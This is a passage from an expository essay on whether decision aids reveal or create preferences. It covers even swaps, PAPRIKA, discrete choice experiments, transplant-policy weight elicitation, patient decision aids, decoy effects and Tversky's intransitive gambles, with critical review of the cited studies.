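- **Rotating reference point.** The options take turns as the one that the others have to match.
- **Restarting.** After eliminating some options, the person goes back to the original descriptions of those that remain, which discards whatever bias had built up.

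Suppose a minute is really worth £5.50 to the flat-hunter, so B is the better flat. Scale compatibility doesn't bias her, but she gives losses 1.2 times their proper weight. If she adjusts A to match B's commute, she gains 20 minutes, worth £110. The higher rent counts as a loss, so she will accept an increase of only £110 / 1.2, or about £92. The resulting virtual alternative, a £992 flat with a 20-minute commute, beats B, so A is wrongly ranked above B.

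Now suppose she adjusts both flats to match an imaginary one with a 30-minute commute. A gains 10 minutes, worth £55, for which she will pay £55 / 1.2, or about £46, so its adjusted rent is £946. B loses 10 minutes, for which she demands 1.2 × £55, or £66, so its adjusted rent is £934, and B correctly wins. She is as averse to losses as before, but each adjustment now involves a loss, higher rent for A and a longer commute for B.

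Averaging her original two answers would not have had this effect. In both questions, A's rent went up and its commute got shorter, so loss aversion made the rent seem too important each time. Averaging would reduce only the bias that reverses when the unit of the answer changes.

The three researchers tested their techniques on simulated people. Their earlier talk, *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, describes the setup. Each simulated person had exact weights for three, five or eight attributes. The simulation multiplied the weight of the attribute in which the person gave an answer by 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5. If an attribute got worse, the simulation multiplied its weight by 1, 1.2 or 1.4. In half of the settings, it also added random errors. The team chose these factors in light of earlier experiments, including the one on even swaps. A bias of 1.29, enough to reverse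 the choice between the two flats, is close to the middle of the range.

The standard version of even swaps recommended the same option as an unbiased process in 86% of cases. Methods that included the new techniques did so in 92% to 98%. The best of them took about twice as many swaps and was always right when there were no random errors.

These results show that the techniques work on people who have exact weights and distort them in the ways the team assumed. They can't show that real people have exact weights, because the team gave every simulated person a set of them. If the flat-hunter has only a range of acceptable prices, a balanced set of questions will probably lead her to the middle of it. That may be a sensible answer, but the method wouldn't be recovering an unbiased one, because none would exist. Sun's remedy for the apartment experiment raises the same doubt. Combining the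 two kinds of trade-offs put most of the weights between their two original values, as any compromise would, and this alone doesn't show that the new weights are closer to what participants wanted.

### PAPRIKA

Even swaps ask people to fill in a number, which is a matching task. Other aids ask people only to choose. One of them is PAPRIKA, which Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler published in 2008. Their company explains the method in 1000minds' *What is the PAPRIKA method?* It works as follows:

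1. The user lists the attributes that matter and a few levels of each, such as rents of £900, £1,000 and £1,100.
2. The software shows her two imaginary options that differ in only two attributes, each better in one of them. She picks one or says that they are equal, and assumes that they are alike in every other way.
3. The software works out which of the remaining questions her answers have already settled, and drops them.
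4. It picks the question that is likely to settle the most others, and continues until none are left.
5. It then finds a number of points for each level that fits all her answers, and scores each real option by adding up its points.

The method is practical because it skips questions. A user answers about 25 questions for four attributes with three or four levels each, and about 60 for eight attributes. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the software infers that she prefers X to Z, so it never asks her to compare X and Z, which might have revealed a cycle. It also assumes that each attribute adds to an option's value independently of the others. If she prefers a cheap flat with a long commute to an expensive one with a short commute, the software assumes that she would have the same preference if both had a garden.

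The points can rank flats in ways that the user's answers don't settle. Suppose each flat either has or lacks a short commute, a low rent and a garden. The user says that a short commute matters more to her than a low rent, and a low rent more than a garden. Her answers settle every comparison between two attributes, but not whether she would prefer a flat with only a short commute to one with both a low rent and a garden. With 5 points for the commute, 4 for the rent and 2 for the garden, the flat with two advantages scores higher, by 6 to 5. With 5, 2 and 1, which fit her answers equally well, the flat with the short commute scores higher, by 5 to 3.

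The user can also answer questions about three attributes, which would settle this case, but according to 1000minds, questions about two or three are usually enough. If she stops at two, the software still gives her a complete ranking, part of which may come from how it chooses points. It also reports the range of scores that her answers allow, which is a better guide to how much those answers establish about her preferences.

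The company argues that options that differ in only two attributes are the easiest to compare and much less prone to the prominence effect than options with six or more. They probably are easier to compare, but Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a strong prominence effect with highway safety programs that also differed in only two attributes.

### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers also ask people to choose between made-up options, but they describe each one in full. Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, used one to study how the public thinks governments should fund health care. They described each treatment by seven attributes, including its main benefit, whether it was good value for money, and the average age of the patients. Each attribute had between two and six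 levels, giving 2,304 possible treatments and more than two million possible pairs.

Nobody could answer that many questions, so researchers use a statistical design to pick a small set of pairs in which the attributes vary independently. Whitty and colleagues picked 72 pairs and divided them into 12 blocks of six, and each participant answered one block. Independent variation solves the flat-hunter's problem with real flats, because in the made-up options a high price goes with a bad feature as often as with a good one.

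To analyze such data, researchers usually assume a random utility model in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes. They then find the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose a survey about flats finds that each extra £100 of rent lowers a flat's value by 0.5 units, and each extra ten minutes of commuting lowers it by 0.25. One minute then lowers the value by 0.025 units and one pound by 0.005, so people are willing to pay £5 to save a minute. When each person gives only a few answers, this figure describes the group and may not apply to any particular member.

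Whitty and colleagues asked their 24 participants to think aloud while choosing. Many weighed gains in one attribute against losses in another, as the model assumes. But one participant gave each treatment a tick for every attribute on which it did well and chose the one with more ticks, which ignores how much each attribute matters. Another, torn between helping younger patients and helping those with no alternative, wished for a points system that would supply the weights. The analysis would still give both participants a set of weights.

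### Weights for a transplant policy

These aids can also guide decisions that affect many people. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used hypothetical alternatives to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. In earlier surveys, researchers had typically asked people which of two patients should come first, or which patient attribute should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends. People may know what they want a transplant system to achieve without knowing which rule would achieve it, so the team asked them about results and used a computer to find the rule.

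Each question described two imaginary transplant systems by six results. In one example, option B gave recipients an average of 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it performed 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call. The results did not have to be achievable, so the team could ask about whatever combination would be most informative.

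The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆.

Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. With the two flats, someone who prefers B must value a minute at more than £5. If she then refuses to pay £80 more for a commute ten minutes shorter, she must value a minute at less than £8. The same method works with six results, though the calculation is harder. The algorithm asks up to 30 questions to narrow the range of weights and then, if necessary, goes through a long list of candidates and eliminates those the person's answers rule out.

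Zilberstein and colleagues assume a weighted sum for a mathematical reason. They prove that if people's utilities could take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome even for two people could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results. An aid that allowed for every possible preference would ask far more questions than anyone could answer.

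The 26 participants came from academic communities and answered an average of about 40 questions each. The results exclude people who gave up partway through. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. They gave about 0.1 to the transplant rate for each of two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 to the distance a heart had to travel.

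Each participant then answered ten more questions that the algorithm had not used. Their weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80% of those in which they expressed a preference. The figure rose to 91.2% when the team ignored errors where the two options were within 0.1 of each other in utility. The team also gave AI language models the participants' answers and the written explanations that 13 of them had supplied. The models predicted at most 79.2% of those 13 people's extra answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum, so the simple formula does not seem to have missed much that participants could put into words.

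Finally, the team averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximize the resulting utility. In a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for current US practice. This comparison assumes that the weights are right and tests only how well the policy serves them. The weights also made less difference than the two percentages suggest, because a rule that used none of the answers and gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%. The elicited weights mainly added a better balance, including more transplants for disadvantaged patients.

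The answer "too close to call" is the hardest to interpret. In its basic form, the algorithm takes it to mean that the two systems have exactly equal utility, which narrows down the weights a great deal. But a participant may say it because she can't compare fewer deaths with fairer access, and in that case a small improvement to one system would not change her answer. Zilberstein and colleagues recognize that the answer may not mean exact equality and allow for some error, but their method still assumes that there is a single set of weights to find. If someone's values allow a range of weights, the algorithm will settle on one set within that range, and the result will be as precise as it would be for someone who already had those weights.

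### Patient decision aids

Doctors often give patients decision aids when the best treatment depends on what the patient cares about. An aid might be a booklet or website that explains the options and their risks. Many also contain a values-clarification exercise. A woman with a worn knee might rate from 0 to 10 how much she wants to climb stairs without pain and how much she wants to avoid an operation. Some exercises use hypothetical alternatives to find the point at which she would refuse the operation, for example by asking whether she would still have it if the chance of lasting pain were 10%, then 20%, then 30%.

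Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined 209 randomized trials of decision aids in a Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). Patients who used an aid knew more about their options and felt clearer about their values than patients who received usual care. They were also about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, based on the 21 trials that measured this.

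This last result may look circular. If the exercise helped to form the patient's values, an aid could lead her to care less about avoiding surgery and therefore to have it, and her values would match her choice perfectly. Simon and colleagues found that students' ratings of job features shifted to favor whichever job they were about to choose. If patients do the same, a woman leaning toward surgery will rate the operation's drawbacks as less important, and her ratings will match her choice because her choice influenced them.

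Ratings that patients give after seeing the aid may be a product of the aid. Measuring their values beforehand would avoid this, but those ratings may be uninformed. A woman who rates avoiding surgery at 9 out of 10 because she expects to spend a month in hospital may lower her rating when she learns that most patients go home within days. Her first rating was based on a mistake, and there is no reason to hold her to it.

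The circularity is weaker for some values than for others. Wanting to play with her grandchildren is a basic value that the woman surely had before she opened the booklet. Researchers could record aims like that beforehand, then have someone who doesn't know which aid she used judge which treatment serves them best. If she had chosen that treatment, it would be real evidence that the aid helped. The evidence is much weaker if the "value" is her attitude to the treatment itself, as in a common measure that asks people whether having a screening test would be a good thing for them. People who have just decided to take a test will tend to say yes.

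The trials also don't show that the exercises alone caused the improvement, because the aids provided information as well. A choice usually counted as a success only if the patient knew enough about the options, so patients who learned more could have scored better even if the exercises did nothing to clarify their values. A cleaner trial would give all patients the same information and only half the exercise.

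### Which tests could tell revealing from creating

Researchers judge decision aids by several kinds of success. An aid that creates a preference can pass most of the tests they use.

| Test | What counts as passing | How an aid that created the preference could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | The weights predict answers to questions that the aid did not use | The person settled on a rule during the earlier questions and kept to it |
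| Retest | She gives the same answers again | She remembers her answers or repeats the same reasoning |
| Agreement across methods | Different questions lead to the same ranking | The methods push her in the same direction, or she carries her answers over from one to the next |
| Later satisfaction | She is content with her choice and does not regret it | She comes to like what she chose, or the new preference suits her |

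Prediction is a good test of whether a weighted sum describes someone's answers. The weighted sums in the transplant study did reasonably well, given that guessing between two options would be right about half the time. But the ten extra questions came at the end of the same session, after about 40 similar ones. By then, a participant who had never thought about transplants might have decided to put years of life first. To test for an earlier preference, researchers could ask some of the ten questions at the beginning, before the others could influence her.

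Repeating a question is most informative when people change their answer. In the health-funding study, 22 of the 24 participants made the same choice when a pair of treatments came up again. Whitty and colleagues took this as a sign that their preferences were complete, but the repeat was one of only seven questions, so some people may have remembered their first answer. In another task, participants picked the most and least important features of a single treatment, and only 10 of the 24 picked the same two features again. The lower rate doesn't make this task much less reliable, because someone choosing at random would repeat a choice between two treatments half the time, but a pair of features only once in 42 attempts.

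The Cochrane review found no clear difference in regret between patients who used decision aids and those who did not. This is some reassurance that the aids don't lead people to choose treatments they come to resent. But patients might be content with any of several reasonable treatments, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of where their preferences came from.

Agreement across methods is the most demanding of these tests, and it is the one that even swaps and Sun's trade-offs failed. Failure still has two explanations, since the flat-hunter may have an exact price that one of the questions distorted, or no exact price at all. To separate these, researchers would have to look at what people do afterward. They could randomly assign people who are looking for flats to answer in money, to answer in minutes, or to answer no questions, and record which flats they rent a month later. There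 are three main possibilities:

- The two groups state the same price for a minute, and all three groups rent similar flats. This is what one would expect if the questions revealed a price that people already had, or one that their existing values were enough to determine.
- The two groups state different prices but rent similar flats. The questions distorted what people said and had no effect on what they wanted.
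- The two groups state different prices, and the group that answered in minutes goes on to pay more for short commutes. The questions affected their preferences as well as their answers.

The researchers would have to hide the aid's recommendation from participants, because otherwise the groups might rent different flats just by following its advice. The third result would also leave open whether the questions had created a preference or changed an old one. To find out, they could have some participants choose between several pairs of flats at the start. If those early choices already implied a definite price for a minute, and later rentals implied a different one, the questions had changed an old preference. If the early choices were consistent with a wide range of prices, and the later ones with only a narrow part of it, the questions had created a definite preference where participants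 had none.

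## Whether an added inferior option reveals or changes a preference

Adding a decoy, an option plainly worse than one already on offer, can change which of the other options people choose. Decision aids ask about invented options to learn how someone trades one attribute for another, but asking about a decoy should not reveal those trade-offs, since anyone who notices that it is worse will ignore it.

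Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated this with 153 business students, who chose between products described by two numbers each. One set consisted of these beers, with quality scores from a blind taste test:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

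The target is cheaper than the competitor but not as good, so neither dominates the other. The target dominates the decoy, which costs the same and tastes worse, but the competitor doesn't, because the decoy is cheaper than the competitor. The attraction effect is the rise in the target's share of choices when someone adds a decoy like this.

The students chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets. Each product was the target for some groups and the competitor for others, so a general liking for cheap products could not explain the results. One car's share rose from 44% to 66% when the researchers added a decoy that favored it. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 such comparisons, and the average gain across all 24 was 9.2 percentage points. Hardly anyone chose the decoys.

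### Regularity

These results violate regularity, the rule that adding an option to a set cannot raise the probability that people choose one of the options already there. For the beers, it requires

P(target from two beers) ≥ P(target from three beers).

The rule follows from the weak assumption that a person always chooses the beer worth most to her at that moment, and that each beer's worth doesn't depend on what else is for sale. If the target is worth the most of the three beers, it is still worth the most when the decoy is removed. So whenever she chooses the target with the decoy there, she would also have chosen it without the decoy.

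Random utility models allow tastes to differ and values to fluctuate from day to day. They still satisfy regularity, so the random errors they describe cannot produce an attraction effect.

Regularity is also weaker than the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. If adding a decoy changes a 50–50 split to 48% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy, the changed odds violate independence, but regularity holds because neither original share has risen. By 1977, experiments had contradicted most general rules about choice probabilities, and the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described regularity as the only one not yet contradicted.

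Some people could violate regularity and still have firm preferences. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. She may order the steak only after the restaurant adds lobster, because she cares about how a dish compares with the rest of the menu. Students choosing a beer had no obvious reason to care about this.

A decoy might also seem to carry information. Someone who assumes that every beer on a list sells reasonably well may infer from the decoy that cheap, mediocre beer is popular. If she wants to buy what others buy, her preference stays the same and only her beliefs change. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested this explanation with beer, cars and television sets and found support for it. They also identified six other influences, including how much people knew about the product and which brand they already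 preferred.

### How a decoy could change a choice

One explanation is that the decoy changes how much weight people give to each attribute. The two original beers differ in quality by 20 points. Adding a decoy that scores 40 widens the range to 30 points, which might make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. If this is right, the decoy changes the rate at which people trade quality for money, and someone with a firm rate should not be affected.

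A worse decoy should then work better, since it stretches the range further. But Huber and colleagues found that moderate and extreme decoys of this type both raised the target's share by about 13 points. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, tested the idea again using gambles with real payoffs. Decoys that doubled the range did not produce a stronger attraction effect. When Castillo altered these decoys slightly so that both of the original gambles dominated them, people chose the target less often, apparently because they gave more weight to the attribute whose range had grown.

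Castillo's results fit better with Itamar Simonson's 1989 proposal that a decoy provides a reason for choosing the target. A shopper who can't decide between price and quality can at least say that the target is clearly better than the decoy. This reason is easy to defend, like "it saves more lives" in the choice between highway programs. But it disappears when both options beat the decoy, so the proposal predicts that decoys dominated by both gambles will have no effect. It therefore doesn't account for the reversal that Castillo found.

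A shopper who relies on such a reason may still have had a preference beforehand. She may have slightly preferred the competitor, then abandoned that preference because she could justify the target more easily.

Others have traced the effect to the way people combine attributes. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) describe a rule that scores an option by its rank on each attribute, weighted by the attention the attribute receives. In a simplified version with two beers, the better beer on each attribute gets 2 points and the other gets 1. The target and the competitor are each better on one attribute, so they tie at 3 points.

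With an added decoy that costs $2.20 and has a quality score of 40, the ranks on price and on quality earn 3, 2 and 1 points. The target comes first on price and second on quality, for a total of 5. The competitor comes last on price and first on quality, for a total of 4. The target is now ahead, although the shopper hasn't changed her mind about which beer is cheaper or which is better.

If she pays more attention to quality, the result depends on how much more:

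| Attention to quality, relative to price | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Tie, 3 to 3 | Target, 5 to 4 |
| 1.5 times | Competitor, 4 to 3.5 | Target, 6 to 5.5 |
| 3 times | Competitor, 7 to 5 | Competitor, 10 to 9 |

Under this rule, a decoy can break a tie or reverse a mild preference, but not a strong one. The shopper also never has to decide how much money an extra point of quality is worth. She has definite views about each attribute and forms an overall ranking based on the options on the shelf.

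In the economist Georgios Gerasimou's model, a person with incomplete preferences cannot compare the target with the competitor, and so chooses the one that is better than the decoy. The decoy helps the person choose without reversing any preference they already had. To test the model, an experimenter has to know which pairs a person regards as tied or incomparable, but Castillo notes that researchers on the attraction effect rarely find this out.

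Marini, Ansani and Paglieri, in *Attraction comes from many sources*, take the effect to suggest more generally that people develop values while deliberating and do not simply express preferences they already had. That inference is reasonable for the options in these experiments, but it doesn't extend to every choice, because a decoy that changes the choice of one shopper in ten is little evidence about how the other nine formed their preferences.

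### Where the effect disappears

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the attraction effect depends on describing products with numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose between familiar things such as films and fruit. None of the studies showed a significant attraction effect. When they added a diluted grape drink to a choice between grape and cherry, the share choosing ordinary grape fell from 53% to 39%. This fall was not quite significant, but a similar fall for a brand of bottled water was significant.

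In one experiment, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy that was worse than the risky gamble. Some saw the chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw the same chance as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Prizes (safe, risky) | Chance of winning | Risky gamble's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197, $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| $197, $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
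| $12, $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| $12, $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy changed people's choices only when they saw the gambles as numbers, not when they saw them on a wheel. But the format itself affected choices, mainly when there was no decoy. More people then chose the risky gamble if they saw the wheel than if they saw numbers. Some people's choices must therefore have depended on how the gambles were described, so they can hardly have had a firm ranking of the two.

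Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported similar difficulties in the same year. They tested 91 sets of options and found a significant attraction effect in 24% of those that used only numbers and 4% of those that used pictures or verbal descriptions.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these studies did not meet the conditions the effect requires. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists the conditions they gave. People must not strongly prefer one of the original options or differ too much in how they weigh the attributes. They must be able to see that the target dominates the decoy, and they must not find the decoy especially appealing or repellent. A few of Frederick and colleagues' studies fail the last condition, because their decoys included a moldy orange and a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water.

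If decoys work only on people who are nearly indifferent, they affect choices only where people had no strong preference. This reply defends the attraction effect but makes it much less of a threat to the idea that people have preferences. It is hard to check from group results, though. In the 1982 experiment, students split 75 to 25 over both the television sets and the lotteries when there was no decoy, yet decoys raised the target's share by an average of 16 points for television sets and only 2 points for lotteries. The number of people who were nearly indifferent can't be inferred from a group's split, since even an equal split could occur if half the group strongly preferred each option.

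Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) tested the attraction effect more fairly in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* by having people choose between films. They met all the conditions in the reply and still found no effect.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers a possible explanation: the decoy must lose clearly to the target but not to the competitor when people compare whole options. For example, people might judge which of three rectangles is biggest. Two have the same area, one measuring 10 by 5 and the other 5 by 10, while the decoy measures 10 by 4. Only the first rectangle dominates the decoy when width and height are compared separately, but anyone who judges by area sees that the decoy is smaller than both. The paper's four experiments support this idea. Three rectangles arranged in a triangle produced no overall effect, whereas star shapes designed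 to make the decoy look much worse beside the target than beside the competitor did produce one.

The same reasoning could apply to films. Someone with an overall opinion of two good films will probably think a bad sequel is worse than both, so the sequel gives her no reason to choose one over the other. But someone comparing beers by price and quality score may have no overall opinion of them, so she notices only which beer is better on each attribute. If so, the attraction effect is most likely when people have not yet combined the attributes into a single value.

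The effect of an added inferior option may depend less on whether the options are shown as pictures than on whether people can see an attribute as an amount. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visual attributes that people can perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, from purely qualitative ones, such as color.

### Wine and fan subscriptions

Most experiments on decoys have not involved real purchases. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews 460 tests of how the set of products on offer affects people's choices. The tests became more realistic over the years, but most still had no economic consequences for the people choosing. Lang nevertheless rates the attraction effect as one of the two best-supported effects of this kind.

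Devine, Goulding and colleagues looked for decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025). They identified 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on a wine app, and compared how often customers bought each wine in stores with different selections. Customers were more likely to buy a wine that dominated the other wines on offer, but the shift was only about 1%. Its size also depended on customers' experience of buying these wines.

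The data came from loyalty cards and contained no record of what was on the shelves. Devine and colleagues inferred which wines were available from what people bought in the same store on the same day. They also compared each pair with the average price and rating of the other wines. A wine can be cheaper and better rated than this average without dominating any particular bottle, as when the alternatives are one very cheap, poor wine and one very expensive, good one. Because the selections weren't assigned at random, shops with different selections may also have had different customers.

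Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how firm anyone's preferences were. An overall shift of one percentage point could mean that every shopper became one point more likely to choose the target, or that nine in ten were unaffected while the undecided tenth became ten points more likely to choose it.

Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, tried to create decoys on a Japanese website where fans support artists through monthly plans. An artist might offer a basic plan at 300 yen and a better one at 500 yen. A decoy would be a 1,000-yen plan with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. The researchers emailed a random group of artists to suggest adding such a plan, and compared their later sales with those of artists who received no email.

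Only 4.4% of the artists who got the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the others. The researchers found a clear rise in sales only among artists in the middle half of the sales distribution, which they put at 5.7%. But that figure comes from a coefficient of 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales, which literally means that a decoy multiplied sales by more than 300. That is implausible, and the coefficient doesn't correspond to a 5.7% rise either, so the experiment provides no usable estimate of the effect's size.

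The rise also came from artists gaining more supporters, with no increase in what the average supporter paid. An attraction effect should mainly move fans from the basic plan to the better one, which would raise the average payment. A fan who wants to give an artist more money also may not see a 1,000 yen plan as inferior.

The researchers' earlier observational data are closer to what the theory predicts. New customers were more likely to choose the better plan over the basic one when the artist had added a decoy, and this difference was smaller among people who supported several artists. But those artists had decided for themselves whether to add a decoy.

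### The broadband experiment

Which?'s *Decoy offers and consumer choice* reports a much larger effect. Which?, a British consumer organization that wants regulators to act against decoys, had 4,036 people choose between home broadband packages in 2024. They first chose between pairs of packages at neighboring speeds, such as 67 and 150 megabits per second, until they settled on one. After some survey questions, they chose among that package, the next fastest one as the target, and a decoy. The decoy was slower than the target and either cost the same or was £1 a month cheaper. Everyone made this second choice twice, once with each kind of decoy.

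In 17% of these choices, people took the target, which they had turned down earlier and which would have cost them £36 to £120 a year more. The percentage is based on 6,312 choices by 3,156 people, after Which? excluded those who had answered unusually quickly or slowly and those who had already chosen the fastest package.

Everyone made the second choice with a decoy present, so we can't tell how many people would have switched without one. For the half who saw only three options, the package they had first chosen was also the cheapest, so they could switch only to a more expensive one. In the random utility model, someone who values her first choice 1.6 units more than the next fastest package would switch to that package 17% of the time even without a decoy.

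The 1982 experiment shows roughly how misleading such a count can be. Two weeks after choosing with decoys present, 93 of the students chose again without them. Students chose the competitor without a decoy on 262 occasions, and on 69 of these, or 26%, the same student had chosen the target with a decoy present. Counting only these cases would suggest that decoys sway a quarter of people. But students also chose the target without a decoy on 290 occasions, and on 40 of these, or 14%, they had chosen the competitor with a decoy present. A decoy that favors the target can't explain those switches. Overall, decoys raised the target's share only from 53% to 56%.

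If broadband customers were about as changeable as those students, most of the 17% could be noise. They may have been less changeable, since they made both choices in one survey and some probably remembered their first answer. They were more likely to take the target in the second round than the first, which could mean that their memory of the first answer was fading.

The first stage added its own bias. Which? randomly assigned people different starting speeds, and they tended to settle near where they started. Someone who started with slow packages might have settled on one that was too slow for her and later corrected this by moving up, but someone who started with fast packages and settled too high could not move down if she saw only three options.

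Comparing the groups is of limited help in measuring the decoy's effect. People chose the target 24% of the time when they saw three options and a dominated decoy, but only 11% of the time when they saw five options and a decoy that was £1 cheaper. Which? acknowledges that people who change their minds at random have more options to switch to when there are five. The cheaper decoy was also a reasonable purchase, and nearly twice as many people chose it as chose the dominated one, which left fewer to choose the target. Which? nevertheless tells customers, in *Watch out for these broadband and mobile marketing tricks*, that decoys can push as many as a quarter of people toward a target deal. To measure how many people switch because of the decoy, Which? would have to give a random group the same second choice without it.

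### Firm preferences and open ones

If a decoy overrides a firm preference, it leads people to choose something they like less, so they should tend to reverse that choice when they have time to think. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, ran two experiments in which participants had an incentive to choose quickly but could then revise their choices. Each option had an objective value, so some choices were plainly better. In the first few seconds, participants disproportionately favored the option that dominated the decoy. As they revised their choices, the effect disappeared or became much smaller. It survived only when the original options were equally good.

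These participants had a correct answer to find, but people choosing a beer or a career do not. Someone with a firm preference is still in a similar position, because her first reaction can contradict her ranking of the options. Someone with no preference between two options has no such ranking, so thinking longer gives her no reason to give up the one the decoy made look better.

Decoys therefore seem mainly to sway people who have not settled on a preference. The effect is weak or absent when people probably have an overall opinion of the options, and it fades on reflection unless the options are tied. Decoys probably override an existing preference only when it is mild or the decision is hurried. Castillo found an effect even though one gamble in each pair was worth 20% more on average than the other. The effect was about half as large as earlier studies had reported, but too large to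 be random error. Some cautious participants may still have found the two gambles about equally attractive, so this is not clear evidence that decoys overturned anyone's preference.

A better test would measure each person's preferences first. The woman choosing between law and teaching has no preference when law pays $90,000, but she definitely prefers law at $120,000. Researchers could find the corresponding salaries for many people and later add a worse teaching job to their options. If decoys only affect choices where people have no preference, the worse job should move some people toward teaching at their lower salary and hardly anyone at their higher one.

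The researchers could then remove the decoy and ask again some weeks later, to see whether the choice had become a preference. Huber and colleagues may have seen a hint of this. The effect was weaker when they compared the same students' choices two weeks apart than when they compared different groups, and they thought this was because many students had repeated their earlier answers. If so, some students kept choosing the target after the decoy was gone.

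## Whether intransitive choices are errors

If someone compares beers one attribute at a time, without forming an overall opinion of any of them, a decoy may determine which one she picks. The same habit can lead her to pick A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function fits such a cycle, but it is evidence against the textbook theory only if it reflects what she wants rather than a slip or a change of mind between questions.

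### A sensible rule that leads to a cycle

Suppose an employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. If two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, she ignores the difference and prefers the more experienced one. Otherwise, she prefers the more intelligent one.

| Candidate | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
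| Ann | 120 | 6 |
| Beth | 123 | 4 |
| Cara | 126 | 2 |

Suppose an evaluator ignores score differences of three points. Beth scored three points more than Ann, and Cara scored three more than Beth, so the evaluator decides between each of those pairs on other grounds and prefers Ann to Beth and Beth to Cara. But the evaluator prefers Cara to Ann, because their six-point difference is too large to ignore.

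Tversky (1969) thought that people follow similar rules outside the laboratory. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, he described a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The man adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. When the price reaches $2,593, he realizes that he would rather have the simplest car than pay $504 for all the extras.

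The employer could avoid the cycle by giving each candidate a single overall score, but she would then have to decide how many points of intelligence a year of experience is worth, which her rule doesn't require.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to produce this kind of cycle.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
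| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. He expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

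Tversky ran a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who had chosen the larger prize in most of the neighboring pairs but had chosen E over A. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair a total of 20 times. He counted a student as preferring a gamble if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose E over A 85% of the time.

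The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One described the rule he had followed but told Tversky he didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices. In a second experiment, about college applicants, another student saw that his choices formed cycles and said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

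Tversky selected his participants to find out whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave the same gambles to hundreds of people without selecting them first, stating the chances in numbers and asking every question twice. Only five of 417 students gave the cycle that Tversky's rule predicts among A, C and E both times they were asked. Of another 327, who saw prizes 100 times as large, only one did. More than half of each group consistently ranked these three gambles by the chance of winning.

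Asking people the same questions twice helps to distinguish cyclic preferences from random mistakes. Suppose someone really ranks A first, C second and E third, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. She will show the predicted cycle if she correctly chooses A over C and C over E but mistakenly chooses E over A. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The probability that she does it both times is less than 1%.

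In their second experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez used pie charts, as Tversky had. They estimated that about 6% of people were truly intransitive when they saw only the charts, compared with 1% or 2% when the charts included percentages. They suspect that these people saw two slightly different slices as equal. If so, those people misread the gambles, and their intransitive choices reveal little about what they wanted.

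### Preferences that waver

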